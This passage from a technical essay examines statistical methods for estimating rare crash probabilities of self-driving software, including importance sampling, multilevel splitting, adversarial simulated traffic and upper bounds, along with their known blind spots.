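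The fit was moderate. Given one obstacle that YOLO had detected and one it had missed, the model gave the detected one a higher chance of being detected about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledged that detection also depends on things the KITTI labels leave out, such as weather, time of day and reflections from the road.

### Making the detector miss when it matters

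A crash requires several misses at the wrong moment, which makes it extremely rare. O'Kelly's team chose a run's conditions at the start, but here chance enters at every frame. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore used a proposal distribution that depends on the current state, in this case the distance between the cars. A run's weight is a product with one factor per frame:

w = Π (probability of the frame's outcome under the error model) / (its probability under the proposal)

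Suppose the error model gives a 2% chance of a miss at some distance and the proposal raises it to 80%. Each miss there multiplies the weight by 0.02/0.8, or 0.025. At distances where a miss does no harm, the proposal can leave the probabilities unchanged, so those frames contribute a factor of 1. A proposal that ignored distance would also cause many harmless misses, each lowering the weight without making a crash more likely.

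The researchers trained the proposal with the cross-entropy method, in ten rounds of 100 runs. The weights varied so much that a few runs would have dominated the training, so the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.1, which shrinks a ratio of 10^20 between two weights to 100. The trained proposal kept the detection probability at 98% to 99.9% while the cars were far apart and lowered it as they approached the distance at which failing to brake would cause a crash.

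The final estimates used unaltered weights. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Sampling method | Runs used for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% chance of detection in every frame | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10^−48 |
| 50% chance of detection in every frame | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10^−44 |
| Proposal that depends on distance | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10^−15 |

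The distance-dependent method took about 1,200 simulations per estimate, including training. The 50% method produced more crashes, but they were typically about 10^69 times less probable under the error model, so its estimates were far too low.

An estimate of five crashes in a quadrillion runs is hard to check, since naive Monte Carlo would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash on average. The standard error was 3.8 × 10^−15, about three quarters of the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy looked at how many runs crashed and how probable those crashes were, in place of a benchmark. A proposal can do well on both measures and still miss other probable kinds of crash.

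*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) later tested a similar idea on four simulated systems that failed 2 to 7 times in 100,000 runs, using 10 million naive Monte Carlo runs as a benchmark. With 50,000 runs per trial, the method's average error was 6% to 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for naive Monte Carlo. One system was a pendulum that could fall to either side. A cross-entropy proposal that ignored the pendulum's state sampled falls to only one side, and its estimate was 54% too low. These results support state-dependent sampling at failure rates of a few in 100,000, though none of the four systems included a learned detector.

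### The choice of safety measure

The cross-entropy method learns from the most dangerous runs, so the result can depend on how the tester ranks danger. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared three robustness values. The first was the smallest distance between the cars during a run. The second used averages over time, which gives more weight to a car that stays close for longer. The third was a smoothed compromise between the two.

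When the researchers applied all three to the same 10,000 random runs, the runs rated least safe differed. The proposals also differed after three rounds of training. By the tenth round they were similar, and their estimates of 5.0, 6.8 and 2.0 × 10^−15 agreed within their standard errors. The choice among the three therefore matters most when the tester can run only a few rounds.

The smoothed measure gave the lowest estimate and by far the smallest standard error. Its estimate may have been the most precise, or its proposal distribution may have missed some heavily weighted crashes, as the Interstate 80 search seems to have done.

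### Reaching a rare event in stages

Two years later, the same researchers turned to adaptive multilevel splitting, the staged method that Norden and colleagues had used on OpenPilot. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces multilevel splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 runs. A tester starts with 1,000 ordinary runs, sets a threshold that the worst 100 cross, and replaces the other 900 with copies of those 100. In the 2024 version, each copy repeats the original up to the moment when it crossed the threshold, then continues with fresh random errors. The tester sets two more thresholds and copies in the same way. If 100 of the final 1,000 runs end in failure, the estimate is

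1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

This takes 3,700 runs, 2,700 of which start partway through. The same number of ordinary runs would most likely contain no failure at all. If all the runs in each stage were independent, the relative error would be

√(4 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1)) ≈ 19%

and naive Monte Carlo would need about 280,000 runs to match it. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run share a history.

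Norden and colleagues simulated each altered copy from the start. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, restarted runs partway through, which saves time but requires a robustness value at every step. Their program updates this value from stored results, so it never has to reprocess the run from the beginning.

### Four traffic rules

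The 2024 experiment used a version of PointPillars, a lidar detector. The error model, fitted to 65,500 examples from nuScenes, predicted both misses and errors in position. In a four-second motorway scene, the car had to change lanes to avoid a stationary obstacle while other vehicles moved across its path. The researchers estimated how often the car would break each of four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, though breaking a rule did not necessarily mean crashing.

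Splitting began with 250 runs and replaced the 25 safest at each stage. The table gives violations per 1,000 runs, with the published spread.

| Rule | Reference, 100,000 naive runs | Splitting | Learned importance sampling | Naive Monte Carlo, 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 | 8.8 ± 6.2 | 0.007 ± 0.021 | 12 ± 4 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 | 1.5 ± 2.1 | under 10^−14 | 0 |
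| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 | 4.7 ± 3.4 | under 10^−14 | 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.048 | 0.35 ± 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The importance sampler from the 2022 paper gave an estimate for the rule on holding up traffic that was too low by a factor of nearly a quadrillion. As training went on, the sampler produced more violations but its estimate fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy took this as a sign that it had narrowed to a small set of improbable failures.

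This casts doubt on the 2022 estimate, because a high share of crashes was part of the evidence for it. But the braking test was simpler, with fewer ways to fail, so the estimate may still be roughly right for its error model.

Splitting was clearly better than importance sampling here, but its advantage over naive Monte Carlo is less certain. Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, so reaching an event with a probability of 3.6 in 1,000 takes about 50 stages and 1,600 whole or partial runs. A naive estimate from 1,600 whole runs would have a standard error of about 1.5 in 1,000, less than half the spread the paper gives for splitting.

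For the rarest rule, the splitting estimate was seven times the reference value and its spread was five times the estimate, so most trials must have returned values near zero and a few must have returned very high ones. The reference value is also uncertain, since 100,000 runs would contain only about five violations. The method was sensitive to the number of runs discarded at each stage. If it discarded too many or too few, all the runs could end up with the same robustness value, and there would be no runs closer to failure than the rest for it to copy.

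### Errors that last

Better sampling can't correct a wrong error model. The 2022 estimate of 5 × 10^−15 is close to the chance of misses in seven frames in a row, or about a third of a second of video, if misses are independent and each has a 1% chance. If the true chance of a miss were 2%, seven in a row would be 128 times as likely.

Dependence between frames matters far more. The 2022 model draws each frame's result separately, based on the obstacle's position, type and occlusion. It can therefore represent a car that is hard to detect for several frames because it is far away or partly hidden, but not one that stays hard to detect because of glare or dark paint.

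Suppose a detector still misses 1% of frames overall, but each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The probability of missing seven particular frames in a row is then 0.01 × 0.5^6, or about 1 in 6,400. That is about 16 billion times the probability if misses were independent, though the average accuracy is the same.

Real detectors do make lasting errors. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a KITTI recording in which a lidar detector missed a car for three frames, probably because the car was distant and black. A tracker that assumed an independent 5% chance of a miss in each frame would calculate an 11% chance that the car was still there. Allowing for lasting misses raised that chance to 87.5%.

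In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied how often simulated software detected the car ahead and how long each gap in detection lasted, then measured the effect on driving. Collisions fell as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. When a pedestrian was crossing the road, frequent brief tracking losses were also dangerous, because the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and failed to brake, much as in the Tempe crash.

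An error model can account for misses that persist over time by making the probability of detection depend on whether the object was detected a moment earlier. In their 2023 paper, Piazzoni and colleagues estimated these probabilities by counting how often Apollo's perception software gained or lost objects in nuScenes. But nuScenes labels objects only twice a second, so a detection gap of a third of a second can fall between two labels and go uncounted.

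The cause of an error also affects how long it lasts. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue in *The missing link* that position errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, while those caused by another car's reflective surface will keep recurring. A single persistence rate fitted to all conditions would not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

The 2022 braking model and the 2023 model both start from objects that are really there, so neither produces false alarms. They therefore could not have helped Uber decide whether delaying braking to guard against false alarms was worth the risk. Piazzoni and colleagues also note that properly validating a model fitted to real data requires physical tests to check that the car behaves with the model as it would with the real detector.

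It is even harder to account for objects and conditions missing from the data. According to Salay and colleagues, KITTI's detection images show clear summer days in a small city, so an error model fitted to them has no examples of night or snow. Suppose one car in a million is of a kind the detector always misses, such as a trailer with an unusual shape. The chance of a crash in the braking test would then be at least one in a million, or 200 million times the published estimate.

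## Testing driving software in artificially dangerous traffic at Michigan

In their braking test, Innes and Ramamoorthy kept the traffic fixed and varied only the detector's mistakes. A University of Michigan group led by Henry Liu, co-author of the paper on the curse of rarity, instead varies what the other drivers do in simulation and usually assumes that the tested car perceives them perfectly. The group reports needing thousands of times fewer tests than naive Monte Carlo. In 2025 it used its method to estimate a crash rate for Autoware, a complete open-source driving system.

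### Mostly ordinary traffic

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues began with recordings of real drivers. They kept only highway driving on dry roads in daylight, which left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. They counted how often drivers in a given situation took each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. In the simulation, each surrounding car chooses an action at random once a second, according to these frequencies. This traffic is the base distribution, and a competent car rarely crashes in it.

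In a mile of driving, the cars nearest the tested one take about 350 to 380 actions. If a tester altered them all, each run's weight would be a product of hundreds of factors, which is why O'Kelly's team restricted their proposal tightly. Feng and colleagues altered only about six actions per mile, or 1.5% to 1.7%, reasoning that most crashes involve few vehicles and take only moments. They called the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

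Each second, their program gives every possible action u of every nearby car a score:

V(u) = P(u) · P(crash, given u)

The first factor is how often real drivers take that action in that situation. The second comes from a simple stand-in for the tested car, because the tester can't look inside the real software. The program picks the car with the highest total score and draws its action from a mixture:

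q(u) = ε · P(u) + (1 − ε) · V(u) / ΣV

If every score is zero, all the cars drive normally. With ε at 0.5, the chosen car behaves normally half the time and otherwise favours its high-scoring actions. Suppose real drivers would cut in at this moment once in 10,000 times, and cutting in makes up 80% of the car's total score. This mixture makes the car cut in about 40% of the time, and each cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.0001/0.4, or 0.00025. If the car does something harmless instead, the weight doubles, because the mixture has halved the probability of that action.

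The researchers tested two simulated drivers on 400-metre stretches of highway, aiming to estimate each one's crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. This took 87,400 tests instead of 44 million for a driver built from standard traffic formulas, and 23,200 instead of 141 million for one trained by reinforcement learning.

A poor stand-in can hide crashes in practice, even though in theory it can't bias the result because the mixture leaves every real action possible. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), Yang, Bai and colleagues, including Feng, tested a car using a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car did. The estimate failed to reach the true crash rate, probably because the program detected no danger in some situations where the tested car would crash. Combining a normal, an aggressive and a cautious stand-in gave the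 correct crash rate for three different cars, with 27 to 36 times fewer tests than ordinary traffic required.

### Training on dangerous moments only

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed mixture with a neural network that sets the probability that the chosen car makes its dangerous move. A scoring rule still picks the car and the move.

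Training such a network is hard because crashes are rare. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network after each run by crediting or blaming the steps that led to the outcome, and almost none of those steps have anything to do with a crash. *Dense reinforcement learning* keeps a step only if the surrounding cars' next actions could change the chance of a crash, and it joins the remaining steps as if they were consecutive. In one run, a car cut in and made the tested car brake, which gave another car the chance to change lanes 2.8 seconds later and cause a crash. Training linked the two moves and skipped the 28 steps between them.

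The deletions do not bias the training. Let π(a) be the probability the network gives to action a, and Q(a) the expected reward after that action. The average adjustment from one step is

Σ π(a) · Q(a) · ∇π(a)/π(a) = Σ Q(a) · ∇π(a)

where ∇π(a) is the change in π(a) as the network's parameters change. If no action affects the outcome, Q is the same for all of them, and the sum becomes Q · ∇Σπ(a). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change and the average adjustment is zero. Such a step adds only noise.

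In an experiment where the eight nearest cars simply tried to cause crashes, this filter removed 80.5% of entire runs and 99.3% of all steps. Feng and colleagues say this cuts the variance of the adjustments by about 99.3%, under an assumption they consider valid early in training. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress from the start.

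Estimating a crash rate needs a different reward, because the aim is a precise estimate and not simply more crashes. A run without a crash scores zero, and a run with one scores

r = −(P/q) · (P/q_b)

Here P is the run's probability in ordinary traffic, q its probability in the traffic that the network would create, and q_b its probability in the traffic that produced the training data. Averaging over the training runs cancels q_b and leaves −Σ P²/q over all crashes. Apart from a constant, this is the negative of the final estimate's variance, so a higher reward means a more precise estimate.

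The best possible score is zero, so a network that trains on traffic it creates itself can improve its apparent score by avoiding the crashes that would carry heavy weights. Once it stops producing a certain kind of crash, no training run will contain one to correct it. This happened when the researchers tried it. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Innes and Ramamoorthy's importance sampler later showed the same pattern.

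Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training on runs from a separate, fixed policy, under which the chosen car makes its dangerous move 1% of the time, whatever the network has learned.

### How many tests the method saves

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests in ordinary traffic and 3.21 times per 1,000 tests in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the results from the trained traffic agreed with those from ordinary traffic, including the breakdown by type of crash. This check is fairly loose because the 234 million ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes, leaving a margin of error of about 27% either way.

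Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. This reduction of about 2,100 times is a tenth of the increase in crashes per test, because the trained traffic needed more crashes to reach the same precision. Naive Monte Carlo sampling of ordinary traffic needs (1.645/0.3)², or about 30 crashes. The trained traffic needed about 290 because its crashes carried unequal weights in the estimate.

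| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 m | 190 million tests | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

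These counts leave out the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. But traffic trained against one driving model also reduced the testing needed for a second by a factor of about 1,000, without retraining. A developer could therefore reuse the same trained traffic to test many versions of the software.

For the last two rows, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove alone on two Michigan test tracks: a 4 km highway loop and Mcity, the university's imitation town. A simulator moved virtual cars around a digital copy of each track and sent their positions to the real car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln braked and steered in response to the virtual cars, and collisions with them did no damage.

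The savings on the tracks are less impressive than they look because the researchers simplified the traffic. The full traffic model would still have required about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so they switched to a simpler model based on standard traffic formulas. They therefore used the 156 and 117 laps to estimate how often the car would crash in that simpler traffic. If ordinary testing needs 30 crashes, the 21 million laps quoted for the urban track imply about 1.4 crashes per million laps.

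### Autoware's crash rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan et al., 2025) tested a newer version, Autoware.Universe, in a simulated Mcity. The study restricted the operating domain to city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight without rain.

The first part imitates a driving test. It has 723 cases across 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. Each case runs three times, and a collision in any run fails the scenario. The paper's table of results shows that Autoware passed six scenarios and failed eight. The abstract also gives six passes, but the introduction gives eight and seems to have swapped the two numbers.

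Autoware crashed in 224 of the 723 cases, though the researchers had deliberately included many difficult ones. It failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. It passed all 50 in which a pedestrian used a crosswalk but failed 26 of 33 in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In one of those, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, which the researchers considered low risk. The software braked late and never harder than 2.5 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

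In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route through the simulated town. The researchers used the 2021 scoring method to make dangerous moves up to 3,000 times as likely. After weighting the results, they estimated that Autoware had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) repeats the comparison.

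The estimate depends on how realistically the other drivers make mistakes. In this simulation, they crash because they sometimes fail to notice other cars, traffic lights or signs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how the researchers adjusted the frequency of each error to match crash records. They assumed that the number of crashes an error causes rises in proportion to its frequency. This holds only for small changes, so they repeated the adjustment.

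The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles. Liu and colleagues say this confirms the simulation's fidelity, although they had tuned it to match those records. Matching the overall crash rate also doesn't show whether simulated careless drivers behave realistically in the last second or two before a crash, when the tested car still has a chance to avoid it.

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that a test can underestimate the crash rate if the distances between simulated cars at a roundabout differ from the real ones. They trained a network on recorded traffic at a busy Ann Arbor roundabout to reproduce the real distances, but it produced too many crashes until they calibrated it against real crash data.

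The comparison with human drivers is also uneven because the simulation counts impacts at under 5 mph, many of which would never appear in official records. These minor impacts could hardly explain a 1,000-fold difference, though. The exact ratio is doubtful, but in the simulated town this version of Autoware was clearly far less safe than a human driver.

The software crashed so often that the test barely needed importance sampling. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulated traffic would produce the necessary 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. At the human crash rate, it would take 10 million miles, and importance sampling would be much more useful.

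The 2025 figure is also thousands of times the rate implied by the 2023 track test, unless those laps were much shorter than a mile. Neither rate describes Autoware in general, and I can't tell from the published figures how much of the difference came from the change in Autoware version and how much from the change in traffic model.

### Three faults

Liu and colleagues also examined individual runs and described three faults. In one of them, at a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around a car that had edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed set of scenarios could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it. Laps on which the car got stuck did not count towards the crash rate, so this repair, the only one confirmed, may not have changed that rate.

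Autoware also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which led to several crashes. The third fault was in predicting other cars' movements. While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the middle of the intersection because its prediction software, which didn't account for traffic lights, predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

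### Simulated cars that bypass the sensors

None of these experiments tested learned perception. In the 2023 track tests, the Lincoln carried cameras, lidar and radar, but it received the virtual cars' positions by radio. In 2025, Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the rest of the system the true position of every object, both in simulation and on the track.

According to the results and discussion sections, these tests skipped perception, although the equipment can run with or without it. Both papers show camera images with virtual cars drawn in, and the 2025 methods section describes such images as input to the driving system. Feng and colleagues had already listed the lack of perception tests as a limitation in 2021.

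The estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles therefore applies to a car with perfect vision. A real detector would probably raise the rate, but the test doesn't measure by how much. A car that planned perfectly but couldn't see orange vehicles would get an excellent score. With true object data, Uber's software could not have kept relabelling the woman in Tempe, so the test would have missed that fault. It could still have exposed the software's failure to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as it did with Autoware.

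Perception could be added to these tests in at least two ways. Autoware already receives a list of objects, so a perception error model could remove or misplace some of them before the list reaches Autoware. The model would need to allow for errors that persist over time. Testers could also run the altered camera images through the real detector, much as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with model cars. Liu and colleagues suggest using newer sensor simulators for software that goes directly from images to driving decisions.

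One small test in the 2025 paper did include perception. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software drove at Mcity at about 20 mph, using only its own sensors. The researchers moved a dummy car and a dummy child into its path on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all five cases in which the dummy car turned left in front of it and all five in which the dummy child crossed away from a crosswalk.

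Autoware had failed both scenarios in simulation, but the results aren't comparable because the cases and speeds differed. Ten passes are also weak evidence. If the cases were independent and equally hard, the Tesla could still fail up to 26% of such cases, at 95% confidence. The researchers presented the test only as a demonstration that their method works on a commercial car.

### Crashes in ordinary conditions

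Liu and colleagues justify their basic driving test partly by citing a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involve no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, a tester who looks only for strange situations will miss most crashes. They cite Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), which analysed 2,100 crashes of such vehicles. Consistent with the claim, about 5% of these crashes happened at roadworks or the scene of an earlier incident, and reports attributed 1.8% to inattention or poor driving.

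But most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes would too, even if unusual conditions were several times as dangerous per mile. In addition, nearly half of the 2,100 crashes involved driver-assistance systems, which rely on a human to supervise. Even the vehicles designed to drive themselves were often driven by a person. In 72% of the 67 cases where one ran into the back of another vehicle, it was in manual mode.

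A road that is ordinary for a driver can also be difficult for a detector, as in Tempe. After matching crashes by their circumstances, Abdel-Aty and Ding found that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for self-driving vehicles as for human drivers. They suspected that cameras and other sensors adapt poorly to changing light, although their data can't confirm the cause. The result also depends on the matching, since in the raw data dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of the self-driving vehicles' crashes (3.5%) than of the human drivers' (4.9%).

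Both kinds of test therefore seem necessary. Autoware's failures with pedestrians show that a basic test can find serious faults without a sophisticated search. But a normal afternoon can also contain a hazard that nobody thought to list, as TaxiNet's trouble with the plane's own shadow shows.

### Choosing 118 cases from real driving

In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a much shorter test based on recorded traffic. They started with 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 of crashes, each 15 seconds long, from a large American study, and selected 118. They described each segment by 48 numbers, such as the car's average speed and its smallest distance to the nearest vehicle.

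Their method first spreads its choices widely, so that rare situations are included. It then gives each case a weight λ, so that the weighted set resembles the whole collection. A common situation gets a large weight and a freakish one a small weight. If Iⱼ is 1 when the tested car crashes in case j and 0 when it doesn't, and Dⱼ is the distance driven, the estimated crash rate is

Γ · Σ λⱼIⱼ / Σ λⱼDⱼ

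where Γ corrects for the way the collection was built, including its excess of crashes. Dividing the result by the human crash rate gives a figure that the researchers call the scaling risk.

The researchers scored two imaginary cars, not a real driving system. Each car failed five of the 118 cases. The one that failed five rare cases scored 0.0001, far safer than a human, while the one that failed five cases that were more common scored 13.9. When the researchers entered the real drivers' own results, the score was 1.18, close to the correct value of 1, but the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 3.14, so the test could not reliably distinguish a car twice as safe as a human from one twice as dangerous.

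The scale of the score also seems wrong. Three of the five cases behind the score of 13.9 had weights above 0.02. If all the weights add up to 1, as their sizes suggest, a car that crashed in all 118 cases would score less than about 230. But a car that crashed every 15 seconds would have more than a million times the human crash rate. This is probably because Γ scales down every failure as if it came from the oversampled crashes, even when the car failed in normal driving. The score may still help to compare two systems, but I wouldn't read it as a crash rate.

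The short test has an advantage over the Michigan laps because its 118 cases add up to less than half an hour of driving. A tester could stage many of them on a track with dummy vehicles and let the car use its own sensors. But the tester must assume that a car that passes one case would also pass the hundreds of recorded segments it represents. That is a large assumption for learned perception, because the 48 numbers describe only how the car and the nearest vehicle move. Two segments can match on all of them even if one took place at noon and the other at dusk.

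## What a search that finds nothing proves

Much larger searches share the weakness of Qian and colleagues' 118 cases. If thousands of simulated runs find no new kind of failure, either the system has none or the search never reached the conditions that cause one. Importance sampling adds a further risk. It uses the runs to estimate a failure rate with an error bar, which can be small even when the search has missed the conditions that cause most failures.

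### A failure that the sampler never reaches

In the earlier example, a failure had a probability of 1 in 100,000 in real use and 1 in 10 under the proposal distribution. A thousand runs produced about 100 failures and an accurate estimate of the real-use probability, with a relative error of 9.5%.

Now suppose the system also has a second kind of failure that nobody knows about. Its probability is 4 in 100,000 in real use but only 1 in a million under the proposal, which concentrates on the first kind. The true failure probability is therefore 5 in 100,000. The chance that a thousand runs contain no failure of the second kind is

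(1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 99.9%

The tester will almost certainly report a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, give or take 9.5%, when the true rate is five times that. The error bar doesn't reflect the missed failures, because the tester calculates it only from the failures the test found.

Importance sampling is still "unbiased" here in the statistician's sense, which means that its estimates are right on average over endless repetitions. About one batch in a thousand will contain a failure of the second kind. That failure has a weight of 0.00004/0.000001, or 40, so it adds 40/1,000 to the estimate and makes it about 800 times too high. The average over all batches is

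0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.04 ≈ 0.00005

which is correct. But a tester usually runs one batch, not thousands.

A 95% chance of seeing the second kind of failure takes about 3 million runs from this proposal, compared with 75,000 from the base distribution. The proposal made the first kind 10,000 times easier to find and the second kind 40 times harder. Some trade like this is unavoidable because probabilities add up to one, so a proposal that makes some conditions more likely must make others less likely. If the unknown failure could be anywhere, no proposal is a safer choice than the base distribution, and the 3/n rule applies again.

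Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, proved the exact condition under which the estimate approaches the true value as failures become rarer. For a failure drawn at random, with each kind as likely as it is in real use, the weight divided by the true failure probability must almost always be tiny compared with the number of runs. In the example, four in five such failures are of the second kind, for which this ratio is 40/0.00005, or 800,000, against a thousand runs. The example still passes the simpler check that a test should contain plenty of failures, because it has a hundred. Checking the exact condition would catch the problem, but that requires the weights of failures that nobody has found.

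### A small error bar on a low estimate

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a sensible-looking proposal distribution can produce an estimate that leaves out an entire failure region. In their theorem, a condition x follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if x is above γ or below −kγ. The tester knows only about the upper region and centres the proposal on γ. As γ grows, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, and the reported error stays modest while the true error grows exponentially.

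For example, suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3.6. The upper region has a probability of about 3 in 100,000 and the lower one about 16 in 100,000. The chance of any one run of the simulation landing in the lower region is about 1.5 in 100 trillion, so the estimate counts only the upper region and is six times too low. With 10,000 runs, the reported error would still be only about 2%.

In a test with two failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve as the proposal found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though its reported error was usually under 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A proposal made of two bell curves did well, but choosing it requires knowing or guessing that there are two regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a similar case with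 three regions, where one type of proposal missed the third. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that a test can produce many failures, all with moderate weights, and therefore a "seemingly reliable" measure of its own error.

This may explain the low estimates for the camera-based system on Interstate 80. Something similar happened at Michigan when a network trained on traffic it had created.

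### An upper bound from the safe runs

Arief's team responded by replacing the estimate with an upper bound. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the method more fully. It relies on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which says that if certain conditions cause a failure, conditions at least as extreme in every respect also cause one. One safe run therefore shows that the whole box of conditions milder in every respect is safe too. For example, if a car stops in time when the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a road with 20% less grip than usual, it will also stop in time at 4 metres per second squared and 10% less grip.

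The method has five steps:

1. Run a rough search, such as the cross-entropy method, and label each run safe or failed.
2. Clear the box of milder conditions under every safe run. All failures must lie in what remains.
3. Train a neural network to tell safe runs from failed ones, then make it more cautious until everything it calls safe lies inside the cleared boxes. The result is a smooth outer boundary around all possible failures.
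4. Find the most probable point inside the boundary and draw a plane through it. Set aside everything on the far side, find the most probable point in the rest, and repeat until nothing is left.
5. Build a proposal from bell curves centred on all these points, and use it to estimate the probability of the whole enclosed region.

The enclosed region contains every failure and some safe conditions, so its probability can't be lower than the true failure probability. If the network is poor, the boundary is too wide and the bound is too high, but the bound is still valid apart from sampling error. The last step needs no further simulation because the network classifies each point.

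The smoothing in the third step matters because the cleared boxes have a jagged edge with many corners. In the driving experiment, using the boxes directly gave 5,644 of these most probable points, while using the network's boundary gave 42.

That experiment simulated a minute of one car following another. The driver in front changed the throttle at random every four seconds, for 15 random values in all, and a standard car-following formula controlled the car behind. Naive Monte Carlo found no crash in 10,000 runs. Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method with one bell curve both gave steady estimates of the crash rate, but two other methods gave higher ones. Since the higher estimates could themselves be too low, the researchers concluded that the steady ones were too low. For one setting of the car's brakes, they say a thousand runs, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to check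 whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. Naive Monte Carlo would need 3.7 months for the same check.

The relative error on that bound was about 1%, but this measures how precisely the method estimates the enclosed region, not how close the region is to the real one. In a simpler random-walk problem, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. The driving experiment had no known true value to compare with.

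### What the guarantee needs

The tester must know the base distribution, and it must not have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values must become rare quickly. Monotonicity is harder to establish. Arief and colleagues plotted samples of the driving conditions two at a time, and the crashes lay on the more extreme side, but they describe the example as only close to monotone. If the car in front brakes harder early in the minute, both cars may be going more slowly when it brakes again.

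For learned perception, the monotonicity assumption often fails. Cloud helped TaxiNet in the afternoon but not in the early morning, so neither more cloud nor less cloud is consistently the harder condition. In Vassilev and colleagues' stop-sign test, confidence could fall as the car got closer, so it would have been a mistake to infer from a safe run at 20 metres that shorter distances were also safe. Arief and colleagues suggest that a network might learn to redescribe such conditions in a monotone form, but leave this to future work.

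The method also needs repeatable runs. If a test fails only one time in ten, as some of Amini and colleagues' flaky tests might, a single pass would mark a box as free of failures when it contains real ones.

Where monotonicity does hold, each safe run shows that every point below it is also safe, so the bound covers the gaps between tested points. It also reduces the number of runs needed for rare failures. However, the bound takes the base distribution as given, so it does not account for unknown conditions of use, and the runs must be repeated after a software update.

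### When the base distribution is wrong

A missed failure region and a wrong base distribution can both make an estimate too low, but they need different remedies. In the example with two kinds of failure, if the tester improves the proposal enough to find both, the estimate becomes 5 in 100,000, which is correct under the base distribution.

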